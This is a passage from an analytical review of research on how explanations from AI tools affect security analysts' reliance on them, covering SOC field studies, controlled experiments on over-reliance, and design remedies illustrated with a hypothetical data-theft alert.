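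Analysts asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4 per cent of queries. For the 950 queries about commands, the figure was 3 per cent, and all of those verdict requests came from seven analysts. Singh and colleagues conclude that most analysts prefer to see evidence and decide for themselves.

That may be true, but the set-up suggests another reason. The model had no access to the internet or the SOC's systems, and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data. Analysts who can't show the model the whole case have little reason to ask it for a verdict.

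The 4 per cent counts requests for verdicts, but analysts may have received far more verdicts than they asked for. In replies about commands, the model often pointed out suspicious behaviour, described risks and recommended next steps, so an analyst who asked only what a command did could still get something close to a verdict.

The analysts put none of these questions to the system that had raised the alert. GPT-4 could explain a command without any information about the detector, but it could not have explained why the detector flagged W7. The queries show what analysts look up during an investigation, but not what they would ask a detector that could answer.

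Analysts in this SOC usually kept their exchanges short. About 41 per cent of queries stood alone, and more than half of the conversations contained only two queries, though conversations occasionally ran to more than 30. A long exchange in which the analyst challenges the system's beliefs would be unusual here.

Usage was also uneven. One analyst sent about 600 queries, while 34 of the 45 were in the low-use group. Thirteen analysts stopped within two months. Most showed no sign of frustration, but one stopped after two wrong answers in a row and another after the model refused a request.

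All the participants were volunteers who worked for one company. Singh and colleagues did not measure whether the model's answers were correct or whether analysts made better decisions with them. Analysts might also ask quite different questions of a system that can search their SOC's own records.

### Feature attributions that analysts rarely opened

Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States tested explanations that came from the detector itself. *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* describes how they added feature attributions to the software used by a team of 11 analysts. A classifier labelled files such as PDFs as malicious, benign or uncertain. For each file, the new tool displayed the ten features that had most influenced the result, with bars showing how strongly each pointed towards "malicious" or "benign".

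The researchers logged what analysts clicked on for 36 days before the tool arrived and 43 days afterwards. The classifier triggered 2,834 alerts in that time, of which analysts escalated 17 for further investigation. The analysis covers those 17:

| | Before the new tool | After the new tool |
|---|---|---|
| Escalated alerts | 9 | 8 |
| Alerts for which an analyst opened the explanation | 2 | 2 |

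Analysts also rarely opened the older explanation that was available before the new tool. The numbers are too small to compare the two versions, but there is no sign that a better display made analysts eager to read explanations.

Part of the reason some analysts didn't use the tool was that it was inside a collapsible menu in a separate program, while the classifier's verdict appeared in the main system, where analysts did most of their work. The researchers held a training day, but some analysts missed it and gave that as their reason for not using the tool.

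However, Nyre-Yu and colleagues thought that moving the tool would not have solved the whole problem. Analysts wanted to know whether a file was malicious, while the attribution showed why the classifier had labelled it malicious. The classifier was also only one of several detection methods that often gave conflicting results, and working out why one of them gave a particular result was not necessarily the quickest way to triage an alert. Analysts could instead look at the file itself or use displays that developers had designed with their feedback.

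The paper reports that the tool did not improve the accuracy of analysts' decisions, but its tables show only how often analysts agreed with the classifier. They agreed in 15 of the 16 cases in which it gave a definite verdict, and the remaining case was still under investigation. This could mean that the classifier was very good or that analysts deferred to it. The deployment is therefore good evidence that analysts seldom used the tool, but weak evidence about accuracy. It is also weak evidence about trust, because only one of the 11 analysts completed the questionnaire.

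The people who maintained the classifier were more interested in the tool. Their job was to find the classifier's mistakes and improve it, so they did want to know why it had labelled a file as malicious. The researchers interviewed three of them, and all three said the display should also show the classifier's confidence in its verdict. The interviews also revealed that analysts might not understand feature names such as "pdf text keyword view", and that the tool did not show which part of a file had triggered a feature. If analysts could jump straight to the suspicious part of a PDF, they might have more reason to open the explanation.

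The interviews also showed that the main maintainer trusted the analysts' judgement more than the classifier's, while the analysts usually agreed with the classifier. If an analyst accepts a wrong verdict and the maintainer then treats it as a human judgement, the mistake could end up in the next round of training. The maintainers sometimes repeated the analysis themselves, which would catch some of these mistakes.

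### Evidence that analysts could put in their own reports

In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, the field study of an AI companion that searches a university SOC's systems and drafts triage reports, analysts used the evidence much more. The study covers 108 tickets on which six analysts chose to use the companion between late April and July 2026.

For the first four weeks, the companion presented its search results as text, and analysts used it on only three tickets. The text was correct, but one analyst insisted on repeating the searches by hand. Analysts normally attached screenshots from services such as VirusTotal to their reports, so the researchers changed the companion to capture a screenshot of each page it consulted. Analysts then used it on 105 more tickets and kept at least some of its screenshots on 90 per cent of those tickets.

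Separate software captured the screenshots, so analysts could quickly check a search result without relying on the language model's text, which can include invented results. Like a log of searches, a screenshot doesn't show how a result affected the model's verdict. We also can't attribute all of the increase in use to the screenshots, because the analysts were becoming familiar with the companion and many had started writing their own instructions for it.

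When asked what would increase their trust in the companion, one analyst wanted to "see the pathway" and how it had reached its conclusion. But analysts asked for an explanation on only one of the 108 tickets, and demanded evidence on six. The screen already showed each search and reasoning step as it happened, so they had less need to ask. The study does not report how often they read those steps.

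Asking the model where its claims came from could be very useful. On one ticket, the model named a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. The analyst had to ask where the address came from to discover that the model had made it up.

Analysts accepted the companion's text more readily than its judgement:

| Part of the draft | Tickets on which the analyst kept or agreed with it |
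|---|---|
| Some or all of the text | 98 of 108 (91%) |
| Verdict | 72 of 108 (67%) |
| Recommendation | 74 of 108 (69%) |

Many disagreements came from the analysts' local knowledge. The companion labeled 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Fifteen of those 26 came from one detection rule, which looks for services that make a private computer reachable from the internet. Such services are common at a university where students run their own devices. The analysts knew this, but the information wasn't in any system the companion could search.

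On 26 tickets, analysts deleted the companion's statement of uncertainty before filing the report. They may have had good reason to be more certain. But unless they wrote down that reason, a colleague who opens the ticket later will see a firm verdict and won't know the companion had expressed doubt.

The percentages in the table measure acceptance, not accuracy, because nobody independently checked the verdicts. On seven tickets the companion said "malicious" and the analyst said "benign". The researchers considered one of these a clear error by the companion and the other six ambiguous. Three analysts handled 100 of the 108 tickets, and they chose which alerts to give the companion. The researchers who evaluated the companion had also built it. By the end, one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." That may mean the companion had become useful, or that the analyst had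 started to rely on it too much.

### Right decisions with the wrong reasons

Moosmann and colleagues tested how well analysts can explain their own decisions. In April 2025 they gave 12 analysts at a European SOC six of that SOC's alerts from some weeks earlier. The analysts had 30 minutes and their usual tools, but no AI. For each alert, they had to decide whether it was a true or false alarm and write down why.

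They made the right decision in 60 of 72 cases (83 per cent). They explained 57 of those decisions, but the researchers accepted only 22 of the explanations (39 per cent).

| Alert | Correct decisions (of 12) | Accepted explanations |
|---|---|---|
| A scheduled scan for weaknesses in the network | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' traffic that a firewall rule allowed | 11 | 1 |
| A blocked attempt to contact an attacker's server | 9 | 5 |
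| A routine Windows connection check | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated data packets on an unstable Wi-Fi connection | 9 | 3 |
| A malicious script that security software had quarantined | 10 | 4 |

(The last column adds up to 23, one more than the total the paper reports.)

The gap between reaching the right verdict and explaining it was clearest for the developers' traffic. Eleven analysts correctly called it a false alarm, but only one could say why. Some confirmed that they had decided because the traffic felt normal.

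Other explanations repeated what the software had already told the analysts. For the quarantined script, some wrote that the security tool had recognised it as malicious, which would be true of any alert from that tool. The researchers did accept the answer that a PowerShell script from the Edge browser is suspicious, because it added information. They generally accepted an explanation if it showed that the analyst understood the alert or would help a colleague, so the 39 per cent is not strictly the share of explanations that named the true cause.

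The analysts may be better at explaining than the exercise suggests. They had about five minutes per alert, and most said this was too little. Moosmann and colleagues also acknowledge that some may have known the reason but expressed it badly.

The answer key is also inconsistent. The paper's main table lists the Windows connection check as a false alarm, but a footnote labels it a true alarm because that machine should never have produced such traffic. If the footnote is right, the nine analysts the researchers marked as correct were wrong.

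With only 12 people, all from one SOC, the exact percentages aren't very reliable. But the gap between 60 correct decisions and 22 accepted explanations is large, and these problems probably don't explain all of it.

Many participants complained of missing information, although nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or the database of the organisation's equipment. The analysts who explained their decisions best had compared several log fields with that database. Even one participant with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest explanations. A tool could help by showing the relevant facts together. For the scan alert, for example, it could show that the source is the SOC's own scanning server.

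### Analysts' reasons as a standard for AI explanations

The results from Moosmann and colleagues suggest that explanations in old tickets are a poor standard for testing an AI system's explanations. In their exercise, 35 of the 57 explanations that accompanied correct decisions were wrong or too vague. A system that named the true cause would score lower for disagreeing with such explanations. A system trained on them might learn to write things like "action was prevented, it is OK", as one participant did.

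Analysts' verdicts make better test data than the reasons they give, but the verdicts still need checking. Twelve of the 72 decisions in the exercise were wrong or missing. Verdicts that analysts reached with an AI draft are also not independent of that draft.

A better standard is the cause that someone has established from the records. Moosmann and colleagues established the causes of their six alerts from incident documentation and the equipment database, although the footnote shows that even a careful answer key can contain a mistake. The developer can then check whether the system's explanation gives that cause, and test separately whether the explanation is faithful.

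Analysts remain the best judges of whether they can understand an explanation and act on it. They also know things that no record contains, such as what students run on a university network. A SOC should collect that knowledge and can often check it, for example by counting how many past alerts about such activity turned out to be harmless.

The reason also affects what happens after the ticket closes. Suppose W7's transfer was a backup sent to the wrong address, and the analyst correctly rules out theft but writes only "looks normal". The backup settings are still wrong, so the next backup will send the company's files to the same address.

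## Do explanations help people reject wrong conclusions?

The field studies recorded whether analysts opened explanations and agreed with the AI, but did not independently check which of its verdicts were wrong. In a controlled experiment, researchers know which advice is wrong, so they can count how often people accept it. Most of these experiments test members of the public on everyday tasks, so their results apply only indirectly to analysts.

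### Why accuracy can hide over-reliance

Suppose a system gives yes-or-no verdicts on 100 alerts and is right about 80 of them. One group of analysts sees only the verdicts, and an equally skilled group also sees explanations. These results are invented:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right conclusions accepted (of 80) | 68 | 76 |
| Wrong conclusions accepted (of 20) | 9 | 15 |
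| Correct decisions (of 100) | 79 | 81 |
| Under-reliance | 15% | 5% |
| Over-reliance | 45% | 75% |

The 79 correct decisions are the 68 right conclusions that analysts accepted and the 11 wrong ones they rejected, since rejecting a wrong yes-or-no verdict gives the right answer. A vendor could truthfully advertise that explanations made analysts more accurate, even though the analysts now accept three-quarters of the system's mistakes.

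The explanations prevent eight mistaken rejections and cause six mistaken acceptances, so they do more harm than good if a mistaken acceptance is more than about 1.3 times as harmful as a mistaken rejection. The ratio is probably far higher than that if the system's mistakes are mostly attacks that it labelled harmless.

The explanations' effect on accuracy also depends on p, the share of the system's conclusions that are right. The explanations raise acceptance of right conclusions by 10 percentage points and acceptance of wrong ones by 30, so accuracy changes by 0.10p − 0.30(1 − p). It rises only if p is above 0.75. If a system were right 60 per cent of the time and analysts accepted its conclusions at the same rates, the explanations would lower accuracy from 73 to 67 per cent.

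An analyst who agrees with an AI's wrong verdict hasn't necessarily relied on it, because they might have made the same mistake alone. A good experiment therefore includes people who work without the AI.

Measuring over-reliance to within about 10 percentage points also takes roughly 100 wrong conclusions from the system. If a SOC's system is wrong on 5 per cent of alerts, someone would have to work out the correct answer for 2,000 alerts to find that many. It would be quicker to mix in test alerts whose answers the SOC already knows.

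### Explanations that persuade whether or not the AI is right

Many early experiments used AI systems that were much more accurate than the participants. Anything that persuaded people to agree with the AI raised their scores, so a higher score didn't show that they had learned to spot its mistakes. Bansal, Wu and colleagues avoided this problem in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) by choosing questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate.

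The participants, recruited online, each did one of three tasks: judging whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for 50 book reviews, or answering 20 logic questions of the kind used in law school admissions. The AI was correct on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the logic questions. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in a review or gave a short argument for an answer to a logic question. Each condition had around 100 participants.

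On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time. When they were shown the AI's answer and confidence, they were right 89 per cent of the time, which was better than either people or the AI alone. Adding an explanation gave 88 per cent, which was not a statistically significant difference. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either.

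The overall scores combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as in the invented example. People wrote the logic explanations, using a test-preparation book, so poor machine-written text can't be the reason for the result on those questions.

The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, people who saw an explanation of its answer were about 5 per cent more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most participants could spot these mistakes themselves. Participants may also have learned to rely on the AI less, because the software told them after each review whether they had been right.

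### Making people think before they see the answer

An explanation can't help someone who doesn't think about it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three "cognitive forcing" designs, meant to make people think harder, with two ordinary designs that showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. One of the forcing designs hid the suggestion until the participant clicked a button. Another asked for the participant's own answer first, then showed the suggestion and allowed a change. The third made participants wait 30 seconds for the suggestion.

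The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Its mistakes came from failing to recognise that ingredient in the photograph, so it suggested replacing another one. The table shows how people did at picking the ingredient when the AI was wrong:

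| | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points, but they still did much worse on these meals than people without AI. Across all the meals, participants got both choices right 35 per cent of the time with the ordinary designs and 33 per cent with the forcing designs, which was not a significant difference. People without AI got both right 17 per cent of the time.

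Everyone who had the AI's help also had access to an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether explanations increased or reduced over-reliance. It shows only that having an explanation on the screen is not enough to prevent over-reliance.

### Why trust and satisfaction are poor measures

Developers often ask users whether they trust a system or find its explanations useful. In the meal experiment, participants who reported more trust followed more of the AI's wrong suggestions when picking an ingredient. Those who trusted or liked the system more also got fewer answers right when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues also found that the designs that reduced over-reliance most got the least favourable ratings. A SOC that chose a design by surveying its analysts might well pick one that does less to reduce over-reliance.

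Explanations can also make people rate an AI as more useful without improving their decisions. Bansal and colleagues had a person select the most telling phrases in the beer reviews, and showed participants phrases for both sides when the AI was unsure. Of the participants who saw these phrases, 70 per cent rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only its confidence. The group that saw the phrases was not significantly more accurate.

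Ratings can still show that a display is confusing or annoying, but not that analysts over-rely on the AI, because an analyst who accepts a wrong conclusion and never finds out has no reason to be dissatisfied.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

People may also accept wrong advice because checking it isn't worth the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this idea in five studies with 731 participants (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2022). Participants had to work out which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. With four exits, a person who guessed would agree with a wrong suggestion only a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for a yes-or-no question.

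Some participants saw only the exit the AI suggested, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. If the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so participants could check the suggestion by following the route.

| What the researchers changed | Effect on over-reliance |
|---|---|
| Added the highlighted route to a small maze (10 × 10 squares) | No difference |
| Added it to a medium maze (25 × 25) | No clear difference |
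| Added it to a large maze (50 × 50) | Lower |
| Wrote the route in words ("left, up, right") on medium and large mazes | Higher than with the highlighted route |
| Coloured the route blue after it crossed a wall in a large maze | None observed |
| Paid 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct answer on a large maze | Lower |

A small maze is easy to solve without help, so highlighting the route saves little effort. Solving a large maze takes much longer than following a highlighted line, and on those mazes the line reduced over-reliance. It also raised overall accuracy on them, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. Written directions contained the same information as the line, but participants had to trace them step by step, and the directions reduced over-reliance no more than giving no explanation did.

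These results show that explanations can reduce over-reliance without forcing. They also suggest that people respond to what a correct answer is worth to them. If a SOC judges its analysts mainly by how many tickets they close, they get no reward for the time they spend checking the AI's work.

The mazes were unusually favourable to explanations, however, because every wrong suggestion came with a visible fault. A language model can write a coherent rationale for a false conclusion without any error as visible as a line going through a wall. Only 15 people saw the blue route, so it is also weak evidence that over-reliance can fall to zero. To produce the blue route, the software had to detect where the route broke the rules, and software that can detect every such mistake could correct its answer instead.

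Software can still do some of this checking in security. It can flag a rationale that cites a nonexistent log entry or places a login after the transfer it supposedly made possible. Highlighting these faults in colour would save the analyst from looking for them, though the software would miss other kinds.

### Can the person verify the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer, and that an account of how the AI reasoned doesn't help in itself. The paper adds that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the kind of explanation.

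Most of the results so far fit this argument. The highlighted route let people verify an exit. Highlighted words in a beer review don't show whether the whole review is positive, so the reader still has to do the original task of reading all of it. An argument for one answer to a logic question can sound reasonable even when another answer is better. People who spotted mistakes in the book reviews probably did so from the reviews themselves.

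People need a reason to check an AI's answer as well as a way to check it. In the meal experiment, the screen listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so participants could compare the list with the photograph and see that one was missing, although they also needed to know how much carbohydrate it contained. With the ordinary designs, they still followed the wrong suggestion 64 per cent of the time.

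In the W7 case, suppose the explanation for "probable data theft" links each of its facts to a record, and the analyst can verify them all in a few minutes. A misdirected backup would fit the same facts, so verifying them doesn't test whether data was stolen. Successful checks might even increase the analyst's confidence in a false assessment.

A more useful explanation would also include a fact that helps distinguish theft from a backup. If the system adds "backup due that night; destination setting not checked", the analyst knows to check that setting next. The check could show that the backup had sent those exact files to A, though it may not prove that nobody stole the data.

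Fok and Weld also distinguish two ways of judging reliance. The first is by outcome, so accepting a wrong answer always counts as over-reliance. The second is by strategy, meaning whether it was sensible to rely on the AI given what the person could have known. Suppose a system is right about 95 per cent of a certain type of alert and an analyst working alone is right about 70 per cent. If nothing suggests that today's alert is unusual, accepting the system's verdict is a good strategy, even if the verdict turns out to be wrong.

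A SOC needs to measure both outcomes, to know how many mistakes get through, and strategy, to judge whether it is fair to blame the analyst. If analysts had no practical way to detect the mistakes, training them to be more sceptical would mostly make them reject correct conclusions.

### What 106 experiments show together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

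| People and AI together, compared with | Average g |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| Whichever was better alone, all tasks | −0.23 |
| Whichever was better alone, when that was the AI | −0.54 |
| Whichever was better alone, when that was the people | +0.46 |

The AI helped people, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Two experiments in the analysis used the same design but had opposite results. In one, people detecting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, but together they reached only 69 per cent. In the other, people identifying birds were right 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent.

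Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. If this holds in a SOC, the junior analysts who most need the system's help will be the worst at catching its mistakes.

Neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence significantly affected how well people and AI performed together. The researchers conclude that the field may want to focus less on both and more on how to divide the work. That conclusion seems too strong for explanations. The analysis measured performance, and a small change in performance can hide a large change in over-reliance, as the invented example shows. It also grouped explanations as different as a highlighted route and a list of influential words. Results varied widely between experiments, and there were too few experiments to test whether explanations worked better with particular kinds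 of AI.

It is still good evidence that adding a typical explanation to a typical system is unlikely to improve decisions much. A vendor that claims otherwise should have to show results from its own users.

Dividing the work between people and AI is promising but barely tested. In nearly all the experiments, the AI gave a complete answer and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. In those three, people and AI together did slightly better on average than the better of the two alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

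### Language models: sources, contradictions and conversation

Language models write much more fluent explanations than the systems in most of these experiments. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether the answers were correct or incorrect. Bansal and colleagues found the same problem with highlighted words and short arguments.

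Sources had a better effect, reducing over-reliance on incorrect answers and increasing appropriate reliance on correct ones. A SOC wants both. The result also fits the argument about verifiability, because a source lets the reader check the answer against something other than the model's own text.

The benefit depends on the quality of the sources. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* acknowledges that junk pages or broken links presumably wouldn't help. A genuine source can also fail to support the claim beside it, as with the "confirmed" domain in the SteamCleanup report. A link therefore helps only if the analyst opens it and notices any mismatch.

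People also relied less on incorrect answers when the explanation was inconsistent. For example, a rationale for W7 might describe the transfer as happening at night and later as unusual activity for office hours. Models can produce such contradictions because their training doesn't make them strictly logical.

A contradiction is a useful but unreliable warning. An analyst could reject a correct conclusion because its explanation is muddled, and a wrong conclusion can come with a consistent explanation. Developers should be wary of having a second model tidy up the text, because it could remove the contradiction without fixing the underlying mistake, and the analyst would then lose the warning.

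Letting people ask about whatever they doubted did not stop them from over-relying on an AI in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), the closest test of this approach. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju gave participants an AI's advice on loan applications. Some explored explanations on a dashboard, while others could ask for them in conversation. The conversation improved people's understanding of the system and increased their trust in it, but both groups clearly over-relied on the AI. Using a language model to make the conversation more natural made over-reliance worse.

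The researchers suggest that both interfaces gave people an illusion of understanding. The participants could learn which details had influenced the AI's advice, but this didn't tell them whether a particular applicant would repay. Asking a rule-based security system "why?" might work better, because its answer can cite records that the analyst can open. An experiment on loans can't show this, though, and its result is a reason not to assume that analysts who can ask "why?" will make better decisions.

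### Evidence from security tasks

Few experiments test how explanations affect security decisions, and some that appear to do so test something else. In Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), probably the largest experiment on AI advice in a national-security setting, 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft with advice from either an AI or a person. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. People with a little knowledge were more prone to automation bias, the tendency to defer too readily to a machine, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most.

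This suggests that a short introduction to AI might make some new staff more likely to over-rely on it, but the study compared people who already differed in knowledge, so it doesn't show what training would do. The participants were members of the public rather than officials, and the experiment didn't compare AI advice with and without an explanation of the AI's reasoning.

Sandia National Laboratories tested explanations before it gave its analysts the feature attributions that they rarely opened. In *Sage Advice?*, Stites, Nyre-Yu and colleagues (2021) asked 200 people recruited online to decide whether each of 80 emails was spam. Half of the emails were spam. Participants always saw a model's verdict and information about the email, such as whether it contained a link or spelling errors. The verdict came either with no explanation or with a graph or table of the model's three or seven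 most important features. The model was right 50 per cent of the time for one group and 88 per cent for the other.

Explanations did not improve accuracy, and people took longer with the seven-feature table than with no explanation. More worryingly, when the model had labelled spam as safe, people were more likely to accept the wrong verdict the more features the explanation showed, especially with the more accurate model. The equivalent in a SOC would be an analyst dismissing an attack that the detector had labelled harmless.

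Nyre-Yu and colleagues later wrote that the number of features in this experiment had no significant effect on whether people agreed with the model. That may be true across all the emails, but their summary leaves out the effect on missed spam.

The effect needs to be replicated, because with the 88 per cent model each participant saw only one missed spam email per version of the explanation. The researchers also created the wrong verdicts by reversing correct ones without changing the features. A real model's mistakes would come with the features that led to them, which might be more or less persuasive. Stites and colleagues found that trust affected how long people took but, according to their slides, not how likely people were to go along with the model.

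Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, had people do two security tasks, each partly alone and partly while questioning a language model. In one, 34 participants from varied backgrounds classified emails as phishing or legitimate. In the other, 24 participants with computer science training, none of them professional analysts, decided whether network traffic records showed an intrusion.

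The researchers measured precision, the share of items that people labelled as attacks that really were, and recall, the share of attacks that they caught:

| | Model alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing: precision | 60% | 73% | 77% |
| Phishing: recall | 100% | 91% | 94% |
| Intrusion: precision | 100% | 73% | 78% |
| Intrusion: recall | 50% | 59% | 75% |

People did better with the model on every measure. The largest gain was in the share of intrusions they caught, which is encouraging given that they found the task unfamiliar. But each person judged only two traffic records alone and then two with the model, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or easier records.

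The researchers also counted how people responded to the model's advice:

| | Phishing | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a wrong answer to match correct advice | 14 | 14 |
| Changed a correct answer to match wrong advice | 3 | 5 |
| Kept a wrong answer despite correct advice | 8 | 6 |

The good changes clearly outnumber the bad ones. However, the model gave far more correct answers than wrong ones, so these counts don't show that people were better at resisting wrong advice than at accepting correct advice. Only 13 per cent of its answers about intrusions were wrong, which is six or seven if there were about 50. Five harmful changes would then be a large share of the opportunities for harm.

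People were more likely to follow a model's advice about phishing when it was worded firmly, and the reported effect corresponds to almost five times the odds. Firm wording helped when the advice was correct and did harm when it was wrong. A system that writes "this is an intrusion" should therefore have a record of being right when it uses those words.

This study tested AI assistance as a whole, so the gains might have come from the explanations, the verdicts alone or the chance to ask questions. In the phishing task, 98 per cent of the model's responses pointed to specific parts of the email, and no comparison group received the same verdicts without those reasons. Neither task included experienced analysts, so it is unclear whether the gains would carry over to them.

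### What the remedies cost

A tool that asks analysts to decide before they see the AI's verdict is easy to build, but it uses up much of the time the AI was meant to save. Even the 30-second wait from the meal experiment would add more than eight hours over 1,000 alerts. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that cognitive forcing also reduced reliance on correct suggestions. With forcing, participants who enjoy demanding mental work made significantly more completely correct choices when the AI was wrong, but the other participants did not.

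The under-reliance can easily outweigh the benefit if the system is usually right. Suppose a remedy reverses the change in the invented example, reducing over-reliance from 75 to 45 per cent but raising under-reliance from 5 to 15 per cent. If the system is right about 950 of 1,000 alerts, analysts will accept 15 fewer wrong conclusions and reject 95 more right ones. The remedy is worthwhile only if a mistaken acceptance does more than six times as much harm as a mistaken rejection. That could be true for an alert about the company's main customer database. For an ordinary workstation, the extra investigations might leave analysts no time for real attacks.

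A SOC could therefore ask analysts for a first opinion only on alerts where a mistake would do serious damage or the system's confidence is low, plus a small random sample of the others. The sample would show how often analysts and the system disagree when neither has influenced the other, and would keep analysts in practice.

Another remedy is to show evidence on both sides. Bansal and colleagues tried explaining the AI's second choice as well as its first, either every time or only when the AI's confidence was low. People who saw the second explanation were less likely to agree with the AI's uncertain answers, but their overall accuracy did not improve. Doubting an answer improves accuracy only if the person then finds a better one.

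Si, Goyal and colleagues found something similar with language models in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2024). Eighty people checked factual claims using either search results or a model's explanations. People with explanations worked faster and were about as accurate, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Giving people one explanation of why the claim might be true and another of why it might be false reduced this over-reliance, but did not make them significantly more accurate than search results did.

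In both experiments, one side could be little more than an argument written because someone asked for it. A model can write a fluent case for almost anything, so analysts need to know which points are based on records and how strong those points are. Showing a weak case and a strong one at equal length could mislead analysts in a new way.

A more radical design withholds the AI's recommendation. Le, Miller and colleagues tested this in *Towards the New XAI* (2024) by showing people evidence for and against each possible answer. Their participants made more accurate decisions than people who received a recommendation and relied less on the AI when it was wrong, though under-reliance rose slightly. This is the most promising of the remedies, but the experiment did not involve security analysts or an adversary who plants misleading evidence.

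For W7, such a display might look like this:

| | Somebody stole the data | The backup went to the wrong address |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for | Foreign login; leaked password | A backup was due that night |
| Evidence against | None recorded | None recorded |
| Not yet checked | Whether the user was abroad; when the password leaked | Where the backup settings send the files |

The transfer and the unapproved address fit both explanations, so the display can show them above the comparison instead of in it. The analyst can see at once that the backup settings are the most useful thing to open, and asks for the system's assessment only afterwards. Reading the table takes longer than reading "probable data theft", and the software must include the backup as a possible explanation. If it leaves out the true explanation, the balanced layout may make the analyst less likely to look for it.
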